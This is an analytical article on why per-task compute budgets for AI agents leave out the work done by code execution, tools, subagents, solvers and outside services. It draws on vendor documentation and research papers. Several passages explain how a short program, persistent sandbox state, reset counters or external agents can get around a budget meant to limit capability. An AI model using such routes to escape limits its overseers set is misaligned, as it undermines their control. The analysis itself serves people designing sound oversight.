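# Computation outside the metered model: tools, code execution and subagents under a per-task budget

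## What a per-task compute budget counts

A per-task compute budget limits the amount of computation an AI system may use while it works on one task. Most such budgets count tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Some instead count arithmetic, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and some count dollars. For a system that only answers questions in text, such a limit covers nearly all the computation. Many current systems also run programs, query search engines and start further copies of language models, and a count of the first model's tokens can leave out most of that work.

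### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives the results and continues. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates new tokens, a process known as inference. Current models often write out their reasoning first. The output then ends with either a message to the user, which stops the loop, or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something and return a result, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the surrounding software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model for another round of inference. Bolin notes that an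 agent could repeat this loop hundreds of times before it produces a final message.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a small example. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. They pass, so it reports the fix. The model wrote mostly short commands and a small edit. The test suite ran twice on an ordinary processor, and how much computation that took depends on the project, which might have forty tests or forty thousand.

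The loop includes the metered model, which is the language model whose own tokens or FLOPs the budget counts, and delegated computation, which is work that anything else does for the task. Some delegated computation runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for the agent's code, and some runs on other companies' machines.

### Why anyone sets a budget

The most common reason to set a per-task budget is cost. In *Budgets*, a worked guide for Anthropic's customers, Avilla (2026) points out that nothing makes an unattended agent stop spending, so a research agent can go on to read another hundred web pages, and a coding agent can retry an unreliable test all night.

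Researchers also use budgets to compare agents fairly. If one agent scores higher than another but uses ten times the computation, its design is not necessarily better. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compares ways of running a search agent under equal budgets, counting the combined price of tokens and tool calls.

A budget might also limit what a system can do. If agents accomplish more with more computation, then an agent held to a small amount should be unable to finish certain tasks, such as a long search for a flaw in someone's software, even if it tries.

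Limiting capability requires a far more complete count than the other purposes do, because even an omission too small to matter for accounting can defeat it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, running code in one of the company's containers (a kind of sandbox) costs nothing extra when the request also includes the current web search or web fetch tool. Otherwise an organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays $0.05 per container-hour. Output from Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens, so a paid hour of code execution costs the same as 2,500 tokens, or somewhat under 2,000 English words. In that hour, a program that tests a million candidate solutions a second gets through 3.6 billion, whereas the model could write out perhaps a few hundred in 2,500 tokens. A budget that leaves out code execution therefore can't be relied on to prevent an exhaustive search, even though the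 missing hour adds at most five cents to the bill.

Token counts can compare two agents fairly if both delegate the same work to the same tools, because the uncounted computation roughly cancels out. But suppose one agent reasons for 50,000 tokens, while the other writes a 2,000-token program and waits an hour for it to finish. Judged by tokens, the second agent appears to use a twenty-fifth of the compute, which may be badly wrong because the count leaves out the computation done by the program.

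### Anthropic's task budget, worked through

Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that gives Claude a token budget for a whole run of the loop. A countdown in the model's context shows how many tokens remain. The count includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results of those calls and its written answer.

The documentation works through a case with a budget of 100,000 tokens. A user asks for a security audit of a code repository, and the agent has a single tool, a command line. The run takes three requests to the model. (An older copy of Anthropic's page labelled these three "turns"; the current one treats them as a single turn made of three requests, and the arithmetic is the same.)

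| Request | Tool output the model reads | Tokens the model generates | Counted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | |

The customer's software resends the entire conversation with each request, so it transmits about 20,820 tokens over the run. The budget, which the documentation says covers "what Claude sees", counts each piece of text only once.

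Two commands produced the 4,000 tokens of tool output. The first printed a small file and ran npm audit, a standard utility for JavaScript projects that sends a list of the project's components to an online registry, which checks them against a database of known vulnerabilities. The reply came to 2,800 tokens. The count excludes the registry's work in producing it and the work of the people and programs that compiled the database. The second command, grep, searched every file in the source folder for a risky function and returned 1,200 tokens of matches. If the folder had been a thousand times larger but contained the same matches, grep would have done roughly a thousand times the work, and the budget would still have stood at 81,000.

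The budget counts a tool's output but not the computation that produced it. It limits how much the model can write to its tools and how much it can read back. This constrains the model when a task requires a lot of reading, but only weakly when a short instruction can start a long computation that returns a short answer.

Even a tool's output need not all pass through the model. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a mode in which Claude writes a program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output enters the model's context. In Anthropic's example, an agent has to find which of 20 employees overspent their budgets. If the agent makes the lookups one at a time, thousands of expense lines enter the context. A script makes the same 20 lookups, filters the lines and returns a few names. On an internal benchmark with 75 tools, this mode cut billed input tokens by roughly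 38 percent with no change in accuracy, though Anthropic found that costs rose by about 8 percent on tasks where each call depended on the one before. When the mode reduces billed tokens, it saves the customer money but makes the token count an awkward measure of computation, because the count falls even though the agent performs the same lookups plus some filtering.

The token count also misses some of the model's own cost. Each new request makes the model work from the whole earlier conversation, and although servers store much of that processing for reuse, the stored text still adds to the cost. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) write, "Raw token counts undercount agentic cost." They cite a profiling study, TraceLab, in which such stored text accounted for about 59.5 percent of estimated cost. A budget that counts every token once leaves this out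 by design.

Anthropic says task budgets are meant to make cost and waiting time predictable and to let a task finish in an orderly way. It does not offer them as a way to limit what Claude can do, so none of this is a defect when the feature is judged by its stated purposes.

### Advisory and enforced budgets

The 100,000-token budget is also advisory, meaning that the model is told the limit but nothing enforces it. Anthropic calls the task budget a soft hint, and Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. With an enforced budget, software outside the model stops the run at the limit.

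Telling a model its remaining budget may not do much to keep it within that budget. In one experiment in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models received the cost of each tool call and their remaining budget, but nothing stopped them from exceeding it. They did not reliably make fewer calls as the cost per call rose. The experiment concerned tool calls rather than tokens, so it applies to Anthropic's countdown only by analogy, but it gives little reason to rely on an unenforced budget where the limit matters.

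For a hard stop, Anthropic points customers to a separate setting, max_tokens, which cuts the model off when its output reaches a fixed length. That limit applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes a hundred requests can use the full allowance a hundred times. The setting bounds the task only if something also bounds the number of requests. The task budget has a similar problem, because a new user message starts a new turn with a fresh allowance, even if the message is only "Continue". Whoever sends the messages therefore decides what counts as one task, although at present the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the context, which reduces the effect.

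Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an enforced dollar ceiling on a whole session for agents that Anthropic hosts on its own machines. The platform adds up the list price of the model's tokens, web searches ($10 per 1,000) and running time ($0.08 an hour). It checks the total before each request to the model and sends no more requests once the total reaches the ceiling. A request already under way still finishes, so a session with a 50-cent ceiling can pause at 53 cents. Avilla set a ten-cent ceiling on an agent writing a market report. The agent paused at 12 cents, after eleven tool calls and before it had written anything to the user. With the ceiling raised to $5, it resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

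Here the budget does stop the run when its count reaches the limit, but the count may not cover all the computation. The limit is still set in money, which tracks computation only loosely. An hour of running time costs eight cents whether the sandbox's processor is idle or fully loaded, and fetching a web page carries no charge beyond the tokens the model reads. The software that enforces a budget can also miss some usage. Docker, a company whose agent software has its own enforced budgets, cautions that its counters are held in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero, and that work handed to an external agent program bypasses enforcement entirely.

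### An accounting identity

It helps to write down everything a complete count would include:

total computation = metered model + code and tools + other models and subagents + outside services

"Code and tools" means programs that run for the agent in its sandbox or on its operator's machines, such as the test suite and grep. "Other models and subagents" means inference by any language model, other than the metered one, that the agent calls or starts. A subagent is a separate model instance that an agent starts for part of its task. "Outside services" means computation by third parties to answer the agent's requests, as the vulnerability registry did. Some operations could fit two categories, since a search engine may use a language model to rank its results and a subagent may run its own code. For the sum to hold, each operation must go in exactly one category. The simplest rule is to sort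 operations by what did the work and who ran it, which puts the search engine's model under outside services and the subagent's code under code and tools.

This is an identity, true by definition, and it makes no prediction. Its use is to show what follows from a limit on one term. Suppose someone enforces a budget B on the metered model perfectly. Then

total computation ≤ B + code and tools + other models and subagents + outside services

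and the right-hand side has no upper bound until somebody limits the other three terms too. Lowering B may even raise them, if the agent responds to a tight allowance by writing more programs.

Different parties could limit those terms, depending on where the work happens. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer can time its own test suite and Anthropic can meter its own containers, but neither can readily find out how much computation an outside registry used to produce a reply.

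Published accounts of agent costs have a similar form. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* calculates cost as token cost plus, for each tool, the number of calls times the price per call. Liu and Li add up costs over every model, tool and subagent call in a run and require the total to stay within a budget. Both cover more than tokens, but the first measures money at a fixed price per call, so hard and easy queries to the same tool cost the same. Liu and Li record resources, money and risk separately because a low figure for one does not imply a low figure for another. The identity here adds amounts of computation, so using it requires a common unit, and tokens, FLOPs, hours and dollars each meet that need only in part.

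The sum omits computation done before the task began. The vulnerability database already existed when the audit started, so a meter that starts at zero with the task records only the lookup, not the work of building the database, even if it covers all four terms. An agent can benefit from its own earlier work in the same way. Anthropic's code containers, for instance, can be reopened for up to 30 days after their creation, so a program can run for hours to build a table of results under one budget, and a later task can read the answer from the file under another.

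A per-task budget could include a share of this earlier computation, but the right share depends on how many tasks will use the result, which nobody knows in advance. The same problem arises on a far larger scale with the training of the language model itself, which per-task budgets leave out by convention.

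## How a few tokens of code start a large computation

When an agent runs code, it writes a program, a sandbox executes it, and the agent reads what the program prints. A token budget covers everything except the execution, whether that takes a millisecond or an hour.

### What happens when a model runs code

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a typical arrangement. Claude writes a Python file and issues a command to run it in a container on Anthropic's servers. When the program ends, Claude receives the printed output, any error messages and a return code, which is zero if the program succeeded. Claude reads all this as text and may then correct the program and run it again.

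Suppose a user asks how many prime numbers there are below 100 million. A simple sieve takes about ten lines of Python, or roughly 100 tokens. The program sets up a table with 100 million entries, crosses out the multiples of each prime in over 200 million steps, and prints one number, 5,761,455. To search up to a billion, the model adds a zero to the program, and the sandbox does roughly ten times the work.

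The model never reads the table, which would be far too long for its context, but it can still use the table later if the sandbox keeps its state. In the setup used for *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), variables and intermediate results persist between tool calls, so a second program can continue from where the first stopped. The sandbox then gives the agent working memory as well as computation, and token counts measure neither.

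Anthropic's sample usage record for a request of this kind lists 105 input tokens, 239 output tokens and one code execution request. The record would look the same whether the program ran for a second or a minute.

### Lin and Xu's argument

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that a code interpreter gives a language model abilities it would otherwise lack. They compare a model that can only write text with one that can also call a tool such as a Python interpreter. Their unit of analysis is the trajectory, the full text of one attempt at a problem, including tool output.

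One of their theorems, which involves no budget, concerns the trajectories that a model produces with at least some small probability ε. According to the theorem, the tool-using model's set of these trajectories strictly contains the text-only model's for some problems. The proof uses a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, a black box that returns m random bits for each input and always the same bits for the same input. The tool-using model can query the oracle, while the text-only model has to guess the bits and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which for 100 bits is less than one in 10³⁰.

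The argument is sound for an oracle but says less about ordinary programs. Lin and Xu offer the oracle as an idealisation of functions such as SHA-256, a standard method of computing a digital fingerprint of a file. But SHA-256 is a published procedure made of simple steps, and a model could in principle work through them in text without guessing anything. What gets in the way is the length of the working and the chance of a slip. (The proof also has a gap. It shows that the tool-using model can produce any text the other model can, with some probability above zero, but not that the probability stays above ε. A model trained to reach for code might rarely write out a solution that it used to write often.)

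Length is the subject of their other theorem, which matters more for budgets. Lin and Xu define the cost of a trajectory y as

cost(y) = tokens in the prompt + tokens the model generates + tokens of tool input and output

and require that it not exceed a budget B. They then group trajectories into strategies. Two trajectories belong to the same strategy, written [y], if they solve the same problem x with the same core algorithm. A strategy lies within the *feasible support* of a model M under budget B if at least one trajectory y′ in the group satisfies both

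M(y′ | x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B.

In words, the model has some chance of carrying out the strategy within the budget.

The theorem relies on the length of code growing more slowly than the length of prose as the computation gets larger. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a loop checks every number up to N, where N might be ten million. The loop takes a few dozen tokens in Python. A model working in prose has to write "for n = 1, I perform the check", then the same for n = 2, and so on, so the number of tokens it writes is proportional to N.

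In Theorem 3.7, Lin and Xu claim that for every non-trivial class of algorithmic problems and any token budget B, there is a problem size n_B at which the tool-using model's feasible support strictly contains the text-only model's. They first show that the tool-using model can follow any strategy open to the text-only model without using its tool. To show that it can do strictly more, they take an algorithm whose written-out simulation grows with the problem size n and choose n large enough that the simulation exceeds B. They argue that the program still fits within B because its length is constant.

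### What the theorem does and doesn't establish

The printed theorem puts its quantifiers in the wrong order. Taken literally, it means that one problem size is out of reach for the text-only model under every budget. No such size exists; if writing out a ten-million-step loop takes 100 million tokens, for example, a budget of 200 million is enough. The proof starts with a budget and then picks a size too large for it, as the subscript in n_B suggests. It supports the statement that for every budget B big enough to hold the program, there is a problem size n_B at which the tool-using model can carry out a strategy that the text-only model can't.

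The program's length isn't quite constant either, because the model has to write down n, which ordinarily takes about log₁₀ n digits. Suppose the prompt and program take 100 tokens apart from the number, each digit takes one token, and the text simulation takes one token per step. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the tool-using model then has the advantage for every n from 10,001 up to numbers about 9,900 digits long. Beyond that, neither model can write down the problem within the budget, unless n has a short description such as 10 to the power of a million. This correction barely weakens the theorem, because log n grows so slowly.

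The input can be much larger than the code. Lin and Xu also give the example of solving a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns with one line of Python, but that system has a million coefficients. If the coefficients have to pass through the model, the number of input tokens grows with n² for a system of n equations, with or without tools. The tool-using model then keeps an advantage only because a model without tools would need on the order of n³ steps to write out the solution. If the coefficients are already in a file in the sandbox, as an agent's data often is, the tool-using model needs to process few tokens.

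A more serious limitation is the condition M(y′ | x) > 0. Language models give almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so a correct program that a model would write once in 10⁵⁰ attempts counts as feasible. The theorem shows that a short program exists and that the model could produce it, but only experiments can show whether the model will find it. The theorem also compares algorithms rather than answers, so a text-only model may still reach the same answer by a different method. For example, it can't add up the first ten million whole numbers one at a time within a small budget, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2.

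Lastly, the cost function counts the tool's input and output but not the computation in between. In the example above, a 10,000-token budget allows loops with more steps than any computer could finish. This cost function is reasonable for Lin and Xu, who want to know what fits in a model's context, which is limited in tokens. But it is not enough for setting a compute budget. Under the corrected theorem, each extra digit in the program multiplies the computation by ten, so even a perfectly enforced token limit puts no useful ceiling on the total. The ceiling has to come from the sandbox, such as a limit on running time.

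### Experiments on running code

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one version with a Python interpreter and one without, both on 10,000 mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from Omni-MATH-512, which has 512 olympiad-level problems.

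| Benchmark | Attempts (k) | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

An AIME edition has 30 problems, so the differences at 256 attempts amount to two or three problems. Omni-MATH-512 is more informative. On 15.4 percent of its problems, the tool-using model succeeded at least once in 256 attempts and the text-only model never did, while the reverse happened on 1.8 percent. Eight attempts with Python also did slightly better than 256 without it, at 68.7 against 68.4 percent.

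Lin and Xu label the tool-using model in this comparison as trained by reinforcement learning but label the other only "Qwen3 8B". If that means the model before their training, some of the gap comes from the training rather than from Python. The NeurIPS abstract of *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* also goes further than the data in calling some problems "fundamentally out of reach for pure-text models". Failing 256 times is good evidence that a problem is hard for a model, but it doesn't show that the problem is impossible.

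In one of Lin and Xu's sample solutions, the model has to count the pairs of whole numbers (m, n), each at most 100, that allow a certain polygon to fit inside a circle. It reasons in text until it has an equation, finds no neat way to solve it, and writes a program of about 27 lines that tests all 10,000 pairs. The program evaluates the equation up to 40,000 times and prints the count, 940. Even at ten tokens each, 40,000 evaluations in text would take 400,000 tokens, about 24 times the limit on a response.

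*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code helps a model because it is a clearer way to think or because it can be run. Six models attempted 1,113 instances of 40 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and route planning. They got 17.2 percent right when they reasoned in ordinary language, and 17.4 percent when they wrote a program and then traced its execution in text. When a Python interpreter ran the same programs, the figure rose to 48.8 percent. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from computation outside the model, which a token budget doesn't count.

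The six were mostly small or older models, among them GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones seem to need the interpreter less. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 percent in ordinary language and 54.0 percent with execution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.4 percent when it traced its programs in text and 77.5 percent when Python ran them, though both of its scores cover fewer than half of the problems. Interpreters remain useful because anyone can make the tasks larger. Tong and colleagues found that execution kept its advantage as difficulty rose and reasoning in text got worse.

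A small study, *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an actual token budget. The researchers first recorded how many tokens a model used on competition problems without a limit, then capped it at a fraction of that number. With 30 percent of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43 percent of problems when it reasoned in code, which the researchers then ran, and none when it reasoned in prose. But Grok 4.1 solved 90 percent either way. The caps were also set separately for code and prose, so the same percentage can mean different numbers of tokens. At most, one can conclude that, for some models, a tight token limit does much less damage if the model can run code.

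### Ten minutes of computing, in tokens

A per-task budget could count FLOPs instead of tokens, so that a processor's work and a model's work are measured in the same unit.

A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs two FLOPs per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses to produce that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Suppose the model writes a program that keeps one processor core busy for ten minutes at 10¹⁰ operations a second. The core performs 6 × 10¹² operations, about as many as the model performs to produce 30 tokens.

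If the program is 200 tokens long and prints 10, a token budget counts 210 tokens and omits the ten minutes it runs. A FLOP budget that includes the sandbox counts 4.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs for the model and 6 × 10¹² for the program, which is only an eighth of the total.

To do the same operations in text at one token each, the model would have to write 6 × 10¹² tokens. That would cost $120 million at Claude Opus 5.5's output price and take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 200 billion times as many as the core used. A processor core is far more efficient than a language model at carrying out a fixed series of simple steps. Including the program's work in a FLOP count therefore adds far fewer FLOPs than the program saved.

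The figures are rough. Many programs work with whole numbers, so a meter that counts only floating-point operations might record zero. Ordinary Python often runs a hundred times slower than the rate assumed here, and at that speed ten minutes of execution would use less compute than generating one token. A model without an interpreter would look for a shortcut or give up rather than simulate 6 × 10¹² operations in text, so the true saving depends on whether a shortcut exists.

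A sandbox with a graphics processor is different, because language models usually run on the same kind of chip and use the same kind of arithmetic. The table assumes a graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second.

| | One processor core | One graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations in ten minutes | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Model tokens that take as much arithmetic | 30 | 3 million |
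| Running time equal to 100,000 model tokens | 23 days | 20 seconds |

With a FLOP budget equivalent to 100,000 tokens, the agent could use up its budget in 20 seconds on the graphics processor, or run a program on the core for more than three weeks. A FLOP limit therefore constrains an agent with a graphics processor, which it might use to train or run another model. The limit barely constrains an agent searching or calculating on a single core, which is all that Anthropic's container provides.

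### Programs that call other tools

A program can also call the agent's other tools. This is called programmatic tool calling, and the script in the earlier example used it to check the expenses of 20 employees. As Anthropic explains, the script pauses at each call, and the request goes to the customer's software, which runs the tool and returns the result. The script then continues without a new round of inference.

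*ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to call tools from scripts, compares this method with direct tool calls by what each adds to the context. Direct calls add every call and every result, while a script adds only its own text and printed output, however many calls it makes. A loop can have the same text whether it covers 20 employees or 20,000.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced a trial version of the feature, reports that the script in the expense example cuts the data reaching the model from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte. On complex research tasks, average use fell 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, so a fixed token budget would cover about 60 percent more of these tasks and their tool calls. Scores on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6 to 28.5 percent.

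According to Anthropic's current documentation, scripts improved performance on benchmarks of multi-step web research by an average of 11 percent and used 24 percent fewer input tokens. Typical savings are 20 to 40 percent on customers' requests that offer the model between 10 and 49 tools. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, costs rose by about 8 percent and scores didn't change. Each turn of these conversations needs only one or two calls, made in sequence, so a script saves no rounds of inference, and the model still has to write it.

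These are all a vendor's figures for its own product. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, compared scripts with direct calls for 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower because incorrectly written line breaks crashed their scripts. When a task needed many calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out at around 70 direct calls, but with a script it made all 100. The tools were dummies that returned their own inputs, so the test measured whether models can write the right calls, not how well a script handles real data.

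Agents that have a command line may not need a special feature for this, because they can already chain programs together and read only the last one's output. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents doing office work, found that scripted calls used fewer tokens than direct calls, with similar or slightly better results. Agents with only a command line did better still, at lower cost.

Scripted tool calls are easier to budget than pure computation in the sandbox, because software outside the sandbox handles each call. Anthropic counts every call from a script separately towards its rate limits, and the customer's software receives every request. A limit on the number of calls would therefore catch a script that makes 20,000 of them, even though a token budget would not, but it wouldn't catch the prime sieve, which makes no calls.

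### Where code helps little

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude normally doesn't run code for simple arithmetic, factual questions, conversation or creative writing. These tasks have either almost nothing to compute or no procedure to follow. A script also helps little when each step depends on a judgement about the last result, as in a negotiation with a customer. The script would have to return to the model after every step, unless it called a language model itself.

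The boundary is hard to draw in advance, though. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each Omni-MATH problem lent itself to computation. The tool-using model's advantage was largest on the most computational problems, but even on the least computational ones it solved about 9 percent more at 256 attempts. In some of these cases the model used short programs to test a guess before attempting a proof. Using more code isn't always better. When Lin and Xu trained the model to call Python earlier, the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

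Running code also doesn't help when the model writes the wrong program. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, 70 percent of the failures to produce a correct answer came from programs that ran normally but gave a wrong result, and only 9 percent came from running out of time. A longer run would therefore have fixed few of them.

Some problems are too large even for a correct program. If testing a key to an encrypted file took a single operation, one core could try every 42-bit key in ten minutes, and the graphics processor could try every 59-bit key in the same time. Modern encryption commonly uses keys of 128 bits or more, and each additional bit doubles the search. To get further, an agent needs a method that avoids trying every possibility, which it may be able to get by calling a program somebody else has written.

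## Search engines, solvers and stored results

An agent can get an answer from an external program without most of the computation counting against its budget. A search engine's operator does much of the work before the task begins. A solver does its work during the call, and the amount is hard to predict from the question. An evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions, runs again for every candidate a model proposes.

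### Search

In the security audit described earlier, grep read every file in the folder. A web search engine can't read the whole web for each query, so its operator does the reading in advance. Programs called crawlers download pages, and other programs build an index that lists, for each word, the pages containing it. To answer a query, the search engine looks up a few of these lists, combines them and ranks the results. The results also depend on the people who wrote the pages, whose labour can't be measured in units of computation.

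The agent receives very little text from all this. In *To Call or Not to Call*, a search returned at most five results, each with a title, a snippet and an address. The researchers asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Searching on every question raised the average scores of six openly available models by 0.11 to 0.20. GPT-5.5 improved only from 0.85 to 0.86, perhaps because it had already learned more of the facts in training. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only on the 39 percent of questions where searching improved its answer.

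A budget can limit the number of searches. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* sets a maximum number of calls for each tool, on the grounds that calls determine how much outside information an agent can reach. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches per question and answered 12.6 percent correctly on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts. With a limit of 10 and a running display of the calls remaining, it averaged about 8 searches and answered 12.8 percent correctly. Such a limit is easy to enforce and restricts how much an agent can look up, but it doesn't measure the search company's computation.

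### Solvers

A solver is a program that handles a class of formally stated problems. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, for example, takes a logical formula and either finds true or false values for its variables that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Suppose an agent asks a SAT solver whether 20 pigeons can occupy 20 holes with no two sharing. The formula has 400 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 3,820 short conditions, such as "pigeons 3 and 7 are not both in hole 5". The solver finds an arrangement almost at once. With 21 pigeons there are 420 variables and 4,221 conditions, and no arrangement exists. This is obvious to a person, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that a proof by resolution, the form of reasoning that underlies most SAT solvers, must grow exponentially with the number of holes. A standard solver without a special method for counting could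 run for days without finishing, even though the agent's script differs by only one digit and the answer is still one word.

The running time of symbolic algebra programs varies just as widely. Factoring a 20-digit whole number takes a moment, but factoring a 600-digit one with the same command may be beyond any computer. Checking a fully written-out proof usually takes time roughly proportional to its length, while finding one can take arbitrarily long. For first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, no computable function of a statement's length bounds the running time of a program that is guaranteed to find a proof whenever one exists.

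### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses an evaluator at every step (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any program. The system selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the system adds the result to the database. One run produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been standard since 1969.

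FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from its language model, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples. Novikov and colleagues write that this makes it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate each new solution. A typical run may not use that much, and AlphaEvolve can also discard weak candidates after small, quick tests. If a run took 5,000 samples and gave each one the full 100 hours, the evaluators would use 500,000 hours, or 57 years on a single machine. With the 1,000-second limit that Novikov and colleagues give as an example for mathematical problems, the evaluators would use under 1,400 hours, even though the model might generate the same number of tokens in both runs.

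Evaluator time can replace model samples when the model writes a program that does the searching. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, many of which involve finding an object, such as a graph, with the highest possible score. A system that calls the model for each graph can try far fewer graphs than a conventional search, because a model call takes vastly more compute than scoring a graph. So they usually had the model write search programs instead. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, in which it could try millions of objects, and it received the score of the best object it found.

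The comparison with FunSearch doesn't show how samples trade off against hours of evaluation, because AlphaEvolve also has better models and fuller prompts. Georgiev and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an autocorrelation inequality, where the aim is to tighten the known bound on a constant. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its tokens cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much. Using it therefore cut the model bill considerably but roughly doubled the evaluation work. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so extra evaluation could not make up for the weaker model.

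Georgiev and colleagues also point out that evaluator hours are proportional to model calls, since every evaluation has the same time limit. In general,

evaluator time ≤ candidates × time limit × processors per candidate.

A limit on model calls thus does bound the evaluators' computation in AlphaEvolve, but only because somebody has also fixed the other two factors.

### Discovery systems in 2026

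Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, went further than AlphaEvolve by continuing to train the language model on the one problem it was trying to solve. A run takes 25,600 samples and costs around $500, which they calculate from the number of tokens. On mathematical problems, each sample contains a program that may run for up to ten minutes, so the programs can use up to about 4,270 hours. At Anthropic's container price of five cents an hour, that would cost $213. The true figure is probably lower, since many programs will finish early or crash, but it is not negligible.

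The same paper shows that evaluator time alone guarantees little. The researchers also drew 25,600 independent samples from the same model without the extra training or any reuse of earlier solutions. On one autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, the samples reached a bound of 1.51004, slightly worse than the best human result of 1.50973. The full method reached 1.50287.

FrugalEvo (Chen, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) sets a budget for each run, but only for the language models. *FrugalEvo* lists the evaluator's processor time among the costs of a search, then concentrates on model spending because it is often the largest part. A run stops when the remaining money can't cover another model call. An expensive model devises strategies and a cheap one turns them into code. On a circle-packing problem, this matched or beat the best known results for $1.68, while two systems with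 several agents had spent about $50 on average. In the OpenAI pair that achieved this, the cheap model's tokens cost a tenth as much as the expensive one's. If the cheap model did all the work, the same budget could pay for ten times as many programs, and the evaluator would have to run them all. FrugalEvo does prompt its models for an explicit limit on the extra computation in each strategy, which amounts to an advisory budget for the evaluator.

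Evaluator hours can also stop being proportional to model calls. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent directs the whole search, running experiments in a sandbox and deciding what to try next. It can run several experiments before it submits a candidate, so the number of submitted candidates no longer measures how much computing took place.

When evaluation is slow, researchers instead use more model output to save evaluator time. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes fast programs that predict which candidates will score well, and real evaluations then correct the predictions. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes experiments that hold the number of slow evaluations fixed and vary how many candidates the model proposes for each. Its theory predicts that extra proposals help only if a well-calibrated predictor screens them. A tight limit on evaluator hours may therefore increase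 the number of tokens an agent uses.

### Oracle machines

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has long had a model for calls like these. An oracle machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1939, is an ordinary theoretical computer with one addition. It can write down a question of a fixed kind, and the correct answer appears in a single step. The random oracle in Lin and Xu's proof is one example. If a machine takes s steps of its own and asks q questions, its running time is

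s + q

however hard the questions are. The actual computation is

s + cost(question 1) + … + cost(question q)

and the oracle model deliberately leaves the costs out, so that theorists can ask what would become easy if a certain problem were free.

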